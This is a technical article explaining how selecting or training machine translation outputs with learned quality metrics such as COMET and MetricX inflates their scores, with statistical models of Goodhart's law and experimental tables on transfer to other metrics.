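# Over-optimising translation metrics: do gains on one learned quality metric carry over to other metrics and to human raters?

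## What are learned translation metrics, and how do they choose translations?

A translation metric is over-optimised when its automatic quality score rises by more than the improvement human raters find in the translations. Developers of machine translation have long used automatic metrics to compare systems because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The most accurate metrics today are neural networks trained on human ratings, and developers have begun to use them inside translation systems too. A system produces many candidate translations of a sentence, a metric scores each one, and the system returns the candidate with the best score. Some developers also use the metric's score to train the system. Both practices raise the score but do not necessarily improve the translations. Much of the evidence comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose shared tasks rank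 systems by human evaluation and whose archived ratings are used to train the main metrics.

### From one translation to a pool of candidates

A neural translation model takes a source sentence x and assigns a probability to every possible translation y. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

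$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the tokens already written. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, producing a single translation. It is the usual baseline in recent work. Older studies tend to compare against beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and gets closer to the most probable complete sentence.

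The translation to which a model assigns the highest probability is often not the best one. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the example of a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom for something that was bound to happen. Beam search translated the idiom literally as "with announcement", in a sentence with a log-probability of -2.82. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their sentences log-probabilities of around -18, making them far less likely. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) cites earlier work in which the most probable output was often the empty string. Findings like these led researchers to look for ways to choose translations other than by probability.

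The model generates each candidate translation in a separate run, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Unrestricted sampling produces too many bad tokens, and in the experiments in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, selecting from such pools mostly performed well below plain beam search. A common remedy is epsilon sampling, which at each step discards every token whose probability falls below a small threshold ε and samples from the rest. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, set ε to 0.02 and drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

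### What goes into a metric

Lexical metrics are formulas that compare a candidate with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU counts how many of the candidate's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, and it penalises candidates that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Neither needs training, but both handle paraphrases poorly. Both human versions of the outbreak sentence are correct, yet they share little beyond the words "The outbreak", so either would get a poor BLEU score if the other were the reference.

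Learned metrics predict how people would rate a translation instead of counting its matches with a reference. Developers take a language model already trained on text in many languages and train it further on translations that people have rated, until its scores come close to those ratings. A reference-based learned metric compares the candidate with a reference, as BLEU does, but it can give credit for different wording. A quality estimation (QE) metric uses only the source and the candidate, so it can be used during translation, when no reference exists.

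Three families of learned metrics recur in the literature: COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. COMET comes from the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners. It includes the reference-based COMET-20 and COMET-22, the QE metrics COMET-QE and CometKiwi, and xCOMET, which marks the errors in a translation as well as scoring it. xCOMET can also run without a reference, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) still uses it that way as a strong baseline for finding errors. BLEURT and MetricX come from Google. Most of these metrics give better translations higher scores, but MetricX gives them lower scores because it predicts how much error a translation contains.

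| Metric | Input besides the candidate | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | reference | higher |
| BLEURT | reference | higher |
| COMET-20, COMET-22 | source and reference | higher |
| xCOMET | source, with or without a reference | higher |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi | source | higher |
| MetricX-23 | reference | lower |
| MetricX-23-QE | source | lower |
| MetricX-24, MetricX-25 | source, reference or both | lower |

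Translation metrics use different scales. In tests by Kovacs and colleagues, the same set of greedy translations averaged 85.2 on COMET-22, 77.3 on BLEURT, 57.2 on chrF and 1.58 on MetricX-23, where lower scores are better. A one-point change therefore means something different on each metric.

COMET encodes the candidate and the reference separately and then combines the encodings, while BLEURT and MetricX-23 process the two texts joined together. All three learn from ratings collected by WMT, so their training data overlap heavily. Most of these ratings are direct assessments (DA), in which raters, most of them not professional translators, give a translation a single score from 0 to 100. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *MetricX-23*, counted over two million such ratings for 2015 to 2021, across 40 language pairs. Some raters are stricter than others, so developers often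 rescale each rater's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. MetricX-23 is then trained a second time on a much smaller set of about 114,000 ratings, in which professionals marked individual errors.

Some kinds of bad translation are rare in the WMT archives, which contain whatever translation systems produced in those years. MetricX's developers therefore add artificial examples, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source or a translation with part of the text missing. They found that without these examples, the metric did not learn even to rate a copy of the reference above a machine translation when it compared both with that reference.

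### What the human raters do

The professional ratings follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for counting translation errors. An MQM rater reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, and assigns it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and a severity. The rater never gives an overall score. A formula derives it from the marks, using weights that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out and that later studies have largely kept:

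- a major error counts 5 and a minor error 1;
- a minor punctuation error counts 0.1;
- a segment too garbled to mark error by error counts 25.

So a segment (usually a sentence, sometimes a paragraph) with one mistranslated phrase, two small stylistic slips and a stray comma scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. Lower is better, and zero means the rater found no errors. Raters in that study marked at most five errors per segment, which capped the score at 25. If several raters mark a segment, their scores are averaged, and a system's score is the average over its segments. The weight of 5 is partly a practical choice. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept the one that best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the ability to tell the systems apart.

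Their results show why the field moved towards MQM. They had professional translators use it to re-rate ten English-to-German outputs from WMT 2020, three of which were human translations. WMT's own single-score ratings had placed one of the human translations last. Under MQM, where lower scores are better, the human translations took the first three places with scores between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine system followed at 2.02. Learned metrics still train mostly on single-score ratings like WMT's. MQM data are better, but *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) points out that most metrics train only on the final score and discard the marked errors behind it.

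MQM needs trained experts, and rating a segment with it can cost up to about ten times as much as giving the segment a single score. The MQM score also grows with the length of the text, because a longer passage has room for more errors. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) propose a cheaper alternative, also called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The rater marks each faulty span as major or minor, without assigning a category, and then gives the whole segment an ESA score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Raters mark the errors first so that they have them in view when they choose the score.

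To test the ESA protocol, Kocmi and colleagues re-rated 13 English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, twice with ESA, using different annotators each time, and once with MQM. Both protocols put 94.9% of the system pairs in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings. The error counts were much less stable. The original raters marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM raters marked 0.53, a gap the study attributes mainly to the change of raters. MQM scores from different campaigns are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons are more useful when the same raters have scored the systems on the same texts.

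Learned metrics agree with such ratings fairly well when ranking whole systems, but much less well when comparing single translations. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, checked the reference-based version of MetricX-25 against the MQM ratings of WMT 2024. Its agreement score for picking the better of two systems was 86.6 out of 100 for English to German and 92.9 for Japanese to Chinese. Its scores for picking the better of two translations of the same segment were 55.7 and 58.2. The two measures are calculated differently (the second also gives credit for correctly predicted ties), so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Still, using a metric to select translations requires the second, harder kind of comparison for every sentence.

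### Two rules for choosing

Both standard selection methods start with a pool C of N candidate translations of the source x, but they score the candidates differently.

QE reranking applies a QE metric to each candidate separately and keeps the highest:

$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{QE}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \mathrm{QE}(x, y)$$

For an error score such as MetricX-QE, the method picks the candidate with the lowest score instead. It runs the metric once per candidate, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N.

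Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to select with a reference-based metric, even though no reference is available. The name comes from statistical decision theory, in which the best choice is the one with the smallest expected loss or, equivalently, the largest expected utility. Here the utility u(y, r) is the metric's score for candidate y against reference r. Ideally one would average that score over all the translations a human might write, weighted by how likely a human is to write each of them. Nobody knows that distribution. MBR decoding puts the translation model's own distribution in its place, and then approximates that distribution by the sample already in hand. Every candidate takes a turn as a stand-in reference, or pseudo-reference, for the others:

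$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y_i \in C} \; \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The substitution is reasonable if the model's samples resemble good human translations on the whole, even where single samples go wrong.

Take a pool of three candidates, A, B and C, and a utility that gives the same value whichever of the two texts serves as the reference. Suppose A and B score 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. The averages are then:

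- A: (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70
- B: (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65
- C: (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55

MBR decoding returns A, the candidate that the metric rates as closest to the others on average. (Many implementations also compare each candidate with itself. If every self-comparison scores 1, the averages become 0.80, 0.77 and 0.70, and A still has the highest.) QE reranking might have returned C from the same pool, because it ignores how similar the candidates are to one another. In *Unveiling the Power of Source*, Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024) describe the two methods as variants of one procedure, in which MBR decoding averages a score over many supporting texts in the target language and QE reranking uses a single supporting text, the source.

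The averaging takes a lot of compute because each candidate is compared with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool. A pool of 20 needs about 400 runs of the metric, and a pool of 128 needs about 16,000. Freitag and colleagues used 1,000 samples per sentence, which comes to about a million runs. Researchers often use a QE metric to shrink the pool first. If QE reduces 128 candidates to 32 and MBR decoding then picks among those, the total is 128 + 32², or roughly 1,150 runs. Researchers accepted the extra computation because early human evaluations favoured MBR decoding with a learned metric over beam search.

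The MBR formula does not include the source sentence x, so the source affects the choice only through the candidates, which the model generated from it, unless the utility metric also takes the source as an input. COMET takes the source as an input but the reference-based form of MetricX-23 does not, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) gives this difference as one reason for monitoring its training with both metrics. When this form of MetricX-23 is the utility, it compares candidates only with each other, and no step of the selection checks the chosen translation against the source. This is odd because the MQM raters whose scores MetricX-23 was trained to predict worked from the source, without seeing a reference. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's successor to the metric, which accepts the source, the reference or both. However, much of the published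 evidence on MBR decoding concerns the 2023 version.

### When the selecting metric also does the grading

In an ordinary evaluation the metric has no influence on the translations it scores. Pombal and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{q} = M(x,\, h(x),\, r)$$

where h(x) is the system's output, r is the human reference, and M is the metric that turns them into a quality estimate. If a metric has helped to produce the output, the expression becomes

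$$\hat{q} = M(x,\, h(x; M'),\, r)$$

where M′ is either M itself or a metric related to it. They call this situation metric interference: the same or related metrics both optimise a system and evaluate it. The interference is direct when the metric picks among finished outputs, as in QE reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric acts on the model's weights, either because developers used it to filter the training data or because they trained the model to score well on it. Pombal and colleagues expected the direct form to distort evaluation more.

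The metric used for selection or training has several names in the literature, including "utility metric" and "interfering metric"; "optimised metric" covers all the cases. How much it compromises an evaluation depends on the selection rule. With QE reranking, an evaluator who reports the same QE metric is reporting the score that decided the choice, so no other candidate in the pool can score higher than the selected output. With MBR decoding, the selection and reported scores are slightly more independent, because the first is an average over pseudo-references and the second uses a human reference that played no part in the choice. But the same network produces both scores, and it may well repeat in the second comparison a mistake it made in the first.

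The usual safeguard is a checking metric, a different metric that played no part in the selection. *Transfer* is the extent to which a gain on the optimised metric also appears on the checking metric or, better, in human ratings. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects with CometKiwi-22 only and evaluates with BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF), MetricX, xCOMET and ReMedy (another learned metric), along with human ESA ratings for English to Japanese. However, xCOMET belongs to the same family as CometKiwi-22.

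Pombal and colleagues point out that the safeguard assumes the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgement. That is a strong assumption for metrics trained on the same WMT ratings. Once a metric has chosen a translation, its score for that translation is no longer an independent measure of quality, and a related metric's score may not be either. It is therefore unclear how much of the reported gain reflects better translations rather than just higher scores.

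## Why does picking the highest-scoring translation inflate the score?

Every metric overrates some translations and underrates others. A system that keeps the top-scoring candidate tends to keep one the metric has overrated, so the winning score is too high on average, even if the metric's errors cancel out over the whole pool. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997.

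In reranking, selection alone inflates the score, because the candidates already exist when the metric scores them and cannot change in response. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism regressional Goodhart, a term from the taxonomy in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The usual illustrations of Goodhart's law involve people who game a measure. For example, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a story from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails and the rat catchers cut off the tails, then released the rats to breed.

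### Selecting on quality plus error

Suppose that the optimised metric's score A for a candidate is its true quality Q plus an error:

$$A = Q + e_A$$

Q is the average score that careful human raters would give, in the same units as the metric. A candidate can score highest because it is good, because the metric's error on it is large and positive, or both. Between two equally good candidates, the one with the larger error always scores higher.

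If A and some other measure B are jointly normal, so that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then the average value of B rises in a straight line with A:

$$E[B \mid A = a] = E[B] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\,\bigl(a - E[A]\bigr)$$

The variance Var(A) measures how widely the candidates' scores spread, and the covariance Cov(A,B) measures how far A and B rise and fall together. Because the system looks only at A when it chooses, the winner's expected value on B lies on this line. Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives

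$$\text{gain on } B = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} \times \text{gain on } A$$

where a gain is the winner's expected value minus that of an average candidate. B can be a second metric or true quality itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for true quality with independent normal noise and describe the search effort as divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

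All these variances are across the candidate translations of a single source sentence. If a metric overrates every translation of a difficult sentence by the same amount, that error cannot change which candidate scores highest.

In a simple example, true quality has variance 1, and two metrics, A and B, each equal true quality plus a shared error and a private error. Each error has variance 0.5, and quality and the errors are all independent. Metric A, the one being optimised, then has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Its covariance with B, the checking metric, is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its covariance with true quality is 1.

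The best of 128 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score on A exceeds the average candidate's by about 2.6 × 1.41, or 3.7. The checking metric shows 1.5/2 of that gain, about 2.75. True quality rises by 1/2 of it, about 1.8. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives these gains:

| Candidates | Optimised metric | Checking metric | True quality |
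|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

Half of the optimised metric's gain is spurious at every pool size, so the spurious amount grows as the pool and the gain grow. Real pools contain duplicates and near-duplicates, so 128 sampled translations vary less than 128 independent draws would. This shrinks all three gains without changing the ratios between them.

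In MBR decoding, a translation's score against a human reference is different from the average score used to choose that translation. The score against the reference therefore acts as a checking metric, even when the same metric produces both scores, but it shares a very large error with the average.

### When is a second metric a fair check?

In the example, the checking metric overstates the true gain by half, although it played no part in the selection. The shared error causes all of the excess. A candidate that wins partly through an error common to both metrics gets the same undeserved credit from each. If B is true quality plus an error of its own, the excess is

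$$\text{gain on } B - \text{gain on } Q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, e_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} \times \text{gain on } A$$

Because the errors here are unrelated to quality, Cov(A, e_B) is the covariance between the two metrics' errors. So the checking metric gives an unbiased estimate of the true gain only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the optimised metric. This condition makes precise the assumption that Pombal and colleagues identified behind checking with a different metric.

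The private error does not appear in the formula. It adds noise to the comparison, but the noise averages out over a large test set. A less accurate metric with independent errors can therefore be a better check than a more accurate one that shares some of the optimised metric's errors. Suppose a third metric has no shared error and a private error variance of 3. Its correlation with true quality is only 0.5, against 0.71 for the two related metrics, but its expected gain is 1.83, the same as the true gain.

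Even if two metrics' errors are independent of each other, the second metric can misstate the gain from optimising the first if its errors depend on translation quality. For instance, if better candidates tend to stray further from the reference wording, a lexical metric such as BLEU will understate the gain, so a fall in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse.

The correlation between two metrics does not show how much error they share. The metrics in the example have a correlation of 1.5/2 = 0.75, the same figure that Pombal and colleagues report for COMET-22 and BLEURT on individual translations. But the correlation would also be 0.75 if quality had variance 1.5 and each metric had private error with variance 0.5 and no shared error. In that case the optimised metric would still gain 3.67 and the checking metric 2.75, but the true gain would be 2.75 instead of 1.83. The two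 metrics' scores would look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires human ratings.

Human ratings would also make it possible to correct the inflated score. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat with Bayesian reasoning. Here, that means multiplying the reported gain by the share of the metric's variance that reflects quality, which is one half in the example. The correction makes the estimate more accurate, but the same candidate still wins if every candidate's score shrinks towards the same average by the same proportion.

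### From exaggerated gains to worse translations

In the normal model, the share of the score gain that carries over to true quality is Cov(A,Q)/Var(A), which is positive for any metric that correlates positively with quality. With such a metric, the highest-scoring candidate is better on average than a random one, and a larger pool raises both its expected score and its expected quality. If the metric is poor, most of the score gain is error, but expected quality still rises.

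In practice, though, the alternative to the selected translation is usually the output of greedy decoding, not a random sample. Greedy translations tend to be better than the average sample because sampling introduces unlikely words. Suppose the greedy translation is 2 units better than the average candidate, and both metrics score it without bias because neither was used to select it. The highest-scoring of 128 candidates is only 1.83 units better than the average candidate in true quality, so switching from greedy decoding lowers quality by 0.17. Yet the optimised metric rises by 3.67 − 2 = 1.67, and the checking metric rises by 0.75.

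Adding the greedy translation to the pool would not reliably prevent this, since its expected score of 2 is well below the best sample's 3.67. Better sampling helps more because it raises the quality of the average candidate. The example is hypothetical, but its outcome is realistic, since Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters did not prefer translations selected with a single metric over greedy ones.

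If some of the metric's errors are systematic or unusually large, selection can also harm translations in a way that is impossible under the normal model. Gao and colleagues give the example of a metric whose training data always favours longer answers. The metric may learn to reward length without limit, and a hard enough search will then find answers that are far too long. This is called extremal Goodhart, where the search reaches outputs unlike those the metric was trained on. Translation metrics have similar gaps, which is why MetricX's developers had to add artificial examples of failed translations to the training data.

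A rare failure can matter a great deal in a large pool. Suppose one sample in 500 is a bad translation that the metric scores above every good one. The chance that a pool contains at least one such translation is about 4% with 20 samples, 23% with 128 and 86% with 1,000. If the pool does contain one, the highest-scoring translation will be a bad one. An ordinary test of the metric's accuracy would hardly reveal this fault, because it affects only 0.2% of translations.

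El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. They assume that the measure equals the goal plus an independent error, and ask whether measure and goal still correlate among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal of limited range, it reaches zero, so further selection is useless. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, and further selection then does harm.

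They suggest a rough limit on selection, which applies only if the errors are heavy-tailed. Even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Picking the best of 128 translations is even more selective, and no translation metric comes near that correlation with human ratings of single segments.

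The reason lies in what an extreme score implies. When errors are normal, a very large error is so improbable that a very high score almost has to come partly from high quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error explains the score by itself, and the score then reveals little about quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work this out for best-of-N selection, the general name for keeping the highest-scoring of N samples. Let u be the share of ordinary samples that score below a given candidate, and q(u) the average true quality of candidates at that position. The winner's expected quality is

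$$V(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position, and it becomes concentrated near u = 1 as N grows. For N = 128, the winner comes from the top 0.54% of the score distribution half the time. A metric can rank most translations correctly and still make poor selections, because selection depends almost entirely on the top of the scale. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling a QE metric does not affect QE reranking.

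Gui and colleagues assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit and that errors are independent of it. If the errors are normal, the winner's quality approaches the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off above the average. With still heavier tails, such as those of a Student-t distribution, it may rise at first but eventually falls back to that of an average sample. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly turned downward for a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, but not for one with 30, whose tails are close to normal. Quality that is still rising at the largest pool tested may therefore fall in bigger pools.

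In this model, heavy tails alone do not make the selected translation worse than the average sample. That happens when the metric's errors vary most on bad translations, even if the errors are normally distributed. The few very large overestimates then all go to bad candidates, and a large enough search finds them. In one such simulation, selecting by the metric failed even though it ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reach the milder conclusion that when quality and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect.

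*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N selection can keep improving even when scores are heavy-tailed, provided that correct answers dominate the upper tail. For translation, the outcome therefore depends on how good a metric's highest-scoring translations really are.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers often express the strength of selection as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the selected outputs with the model's ordinary samples. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall at any position u in the score ranking, while the winner's position has density N u^(N−1). The divergence between the two is

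$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so its result is in nats, and it assumes that no two candidates tie. A pool of 20 candidates gives about 2.0 nats, a pool of 128 about 3.9 and a pool of 1,000 about 5.9. These figures depend only on the number of candidates, not on the quality of the metric.

Gao and colleagues used this scale in 2022 to chart over-optimisation in language models that follow general instructions. Their counterpart to the translation metric was a reward model, a network that learns from pairwise comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They selected answers with a "proxy" reward model and measured the result with a larger "gold" one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score under best-of-N selection with

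$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The curve starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then declines, while the proxy score keeps climbing. This form was chosen using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and its prediction was then confirmed on pools of up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

The α term closely matches the normal model, in which the gain also grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which this term falls short of the proxy's gain to regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the β term, which bends the curve down and was smaller for larger proxies.

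The gold scores in these experiments came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, not from humans. The same model labelled the comparisons used to train the proxies, because enough human labels would have been too expensive. The curves therefore show how gains from selecting answers with a proxy carry over to the model that labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure any mismatch between the gold model and human intent, and that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

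Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. They model the task as choosing among independent normal variables with limited information from comparisons. The largest achievable gain then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of training comparisons and K the KL budget. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support a harder search. To test the dependence on data, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain followed the predicted square root of log M closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost as well. Either way the returns diminish: going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 11%.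 Their gold judge was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Gui and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check, so they didn't need a model as judge. They tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of the scores contained answers worse than average. One of these reward models did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. In three others, any selection reduced correctness. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, they found no statistically supported decline when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. Hard selection can therefore produce the downturn in Gao's curves, but it rarely did in these pools. A program can check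 code or arithmetic far more easily than a translation, however, so evidence about translation has to come from other metrics and from human raters.

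## Do other metrics confirm the gain?

When a system selects translations using one learned metric, scores on other learned metrics often rise too, but by much less than the score on that metric. Scores on lexical metrics usually fall. *Chasing COMET* (Guttmann and colleagues, 2024) and *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) both found that learned metrics are biased towards systems that used them for MBR decoding, but each covered only two metrics and neither included human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues later tested other researchers' assumption that evaluating with a different metric would avoid this bias.

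### Fourteen metrics, each selecting and scoring

They translated with Gemini 1.0 Pro, giving it five example translations in each prompt, and drew 128 candidates per sentence by epsilon sampling. Of their 14 language pairs, ten go from English into languages ranging from Hungarian and Vietnamese to Igbo and Somali, with sentences from the multilingual test set FLORES-200. The other four pair English with German and Chinese in both directions, with texts from WMT 2023. Fourteen metrics took turns selecting from the same pools, the reference-based ones by MBR decoding and the QE metrics by reranking. All fourteen then scored each set of selected translations. (The example translations in the prompts all had a perfect score on MetricX-QE, so that metric had a little influence on every output, including the greedy baseline.)

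The table gives part of the results, averaged over the 14 language pairs. Each row is a way of choosing the translation, and each column is a metric that scores the result. Lower is better for MetricX-23 and higher is better for the rest. XXL marks the largest version of a metric.

| Selected with | MetricX-23 | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
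| none (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's highest score is for the translations selected using that metric. The selection method guarantees this for CometKiwi, a QE metric, but for the other metrics it is an empirical result.

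Selecting with MetricX-23 cuts that metric's error score from 1.58 to 0.656. xCOMET-XXL also improves, from 82.3 to 85.5. But COMET-22 falls from 85.2 to 84.9, BLEURT from 77.3 to 76.6, and chrF from 57.2 to 50.3. All these differences are statistically significant, but significance doesn't show whether translation quality changed.

Because a point means something different on each metric, it is safer to measure transfer within a single column. The gain a metric shows when it makes the selection itself can serve as the yardstick. For xCOMET-XXL that gain is 7.6 points, and the other selecting metrics achieve these shares of it:

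| Selected with | Gain in xCOMET-XXL | Share of its own gain |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 7.6 | 100% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 4.3 | 57% |
| MetricX-23 | 3.2 | 42% |
| COMET-22 | 2.4 | 32% |
| BLEURT | 1.5 | 20% |
| chrF | 0.3 | 4% |

The gain in xCOMET-XXL score is largest when xCOMET-XXL itself is used to select translations, smaller when the related CometKiwi-23-XXL is used, and smaller still when the selecting metric comes from another developer. Results are worst on lexical metrics, with chrF falling by 1.9 to 6.9 points whichever learned metric in the table is used. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding improves scores on the selecting metric and similar metrics out of proportion to the real improvement in quality.

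Metric families explain only part of the pattern. COMET-22 and xCOMET-XXL belong to the same family, yet selecting with COMET-22 raises xCOMET-XXL less than selecting with Google's MetricX-23 does. COMET-22's own scores show no family pattern. Selecting with CometKiwi-23-XXL leaves COMET-22 at 85.2 and selecting with xCOMET-XXL lowers it to 85.0, but selecting with chrF raises it to 85.7. No learned metric except COMET-22 itself raises it that far. Selecting with one 2023 metric tends to raise scores on the others, while the older COMET-22 and BLEURT move more with each other and with chrF. An evaluator who wants an unrelated metric to check a gain therefore cannot choose by developer alone.

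### What the averages hide

Metrics can disagree more on a single language pair than in the averaged scores. For English to German, selecting with MetricX-23 raises xCOMET-XXL from 90.1 to 92.0 but lowers COMET-22 from 85.6 to 83.9. A developer could therefore report clear progress or a clear setback, depending on which of the two metrics they checked. CometKiwi-22 also falls, CometKiwi-23-XXL and BLEURT hardly move, and chrF falls from 70.1 to 58.9.

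Selecting translations with a metric that works poorly for a language can go wrong, as it does for Igbo. Greedy translations into Igbo average only 16.9 on CometKiwi-23-XXL, compared with 84.6 for Swahili. Selecting with this metric more than doubles its Igbo score, to 36.6. But the error score on MetricX-23 rises from 3.73 to 6.08, chrF falls from 42.7 to 37.9, and AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for African languages, falls from 68.9 to 64.5. Nearly all the other metrics get worse, so checking them is a good way to detect the problem in this case.

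This one language pair also lowers the average gain considerably. Across all 14 pairs, selecting with CometKiwi-23-XXL improves MetricX-23 by only about 0.15. Without Igbo, the improvement is about 0.35, so the average makes transfer between these two metrics look much weaker than it is in most languages.

The metrics used to check a gain can be unreliable too. Greedy translations into Somali average 108 on BLEURT, the highest of any language and far above the 73.5 for German. Gemini is unlikely to translate better into Somali than into German, and MetricX-23, where lower is better, gives German 1.24 and Somali 2.66. A change in BLEURT on Somali is therefore weak evidence for or against a gain.

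### A different translation model and a smaller pool

Pombal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Tower-v2-7B and only 20 candidates per sentence. They used the WMT 2023 texts for English-German and English-Chinese, in both directions, and selected translations by MBR decoding with COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. They concentrated on English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest. The xCOMET scores here come from a smaller version, xCOMET-XL, used with a reference.

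| Selected with | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi-22 | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-23 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
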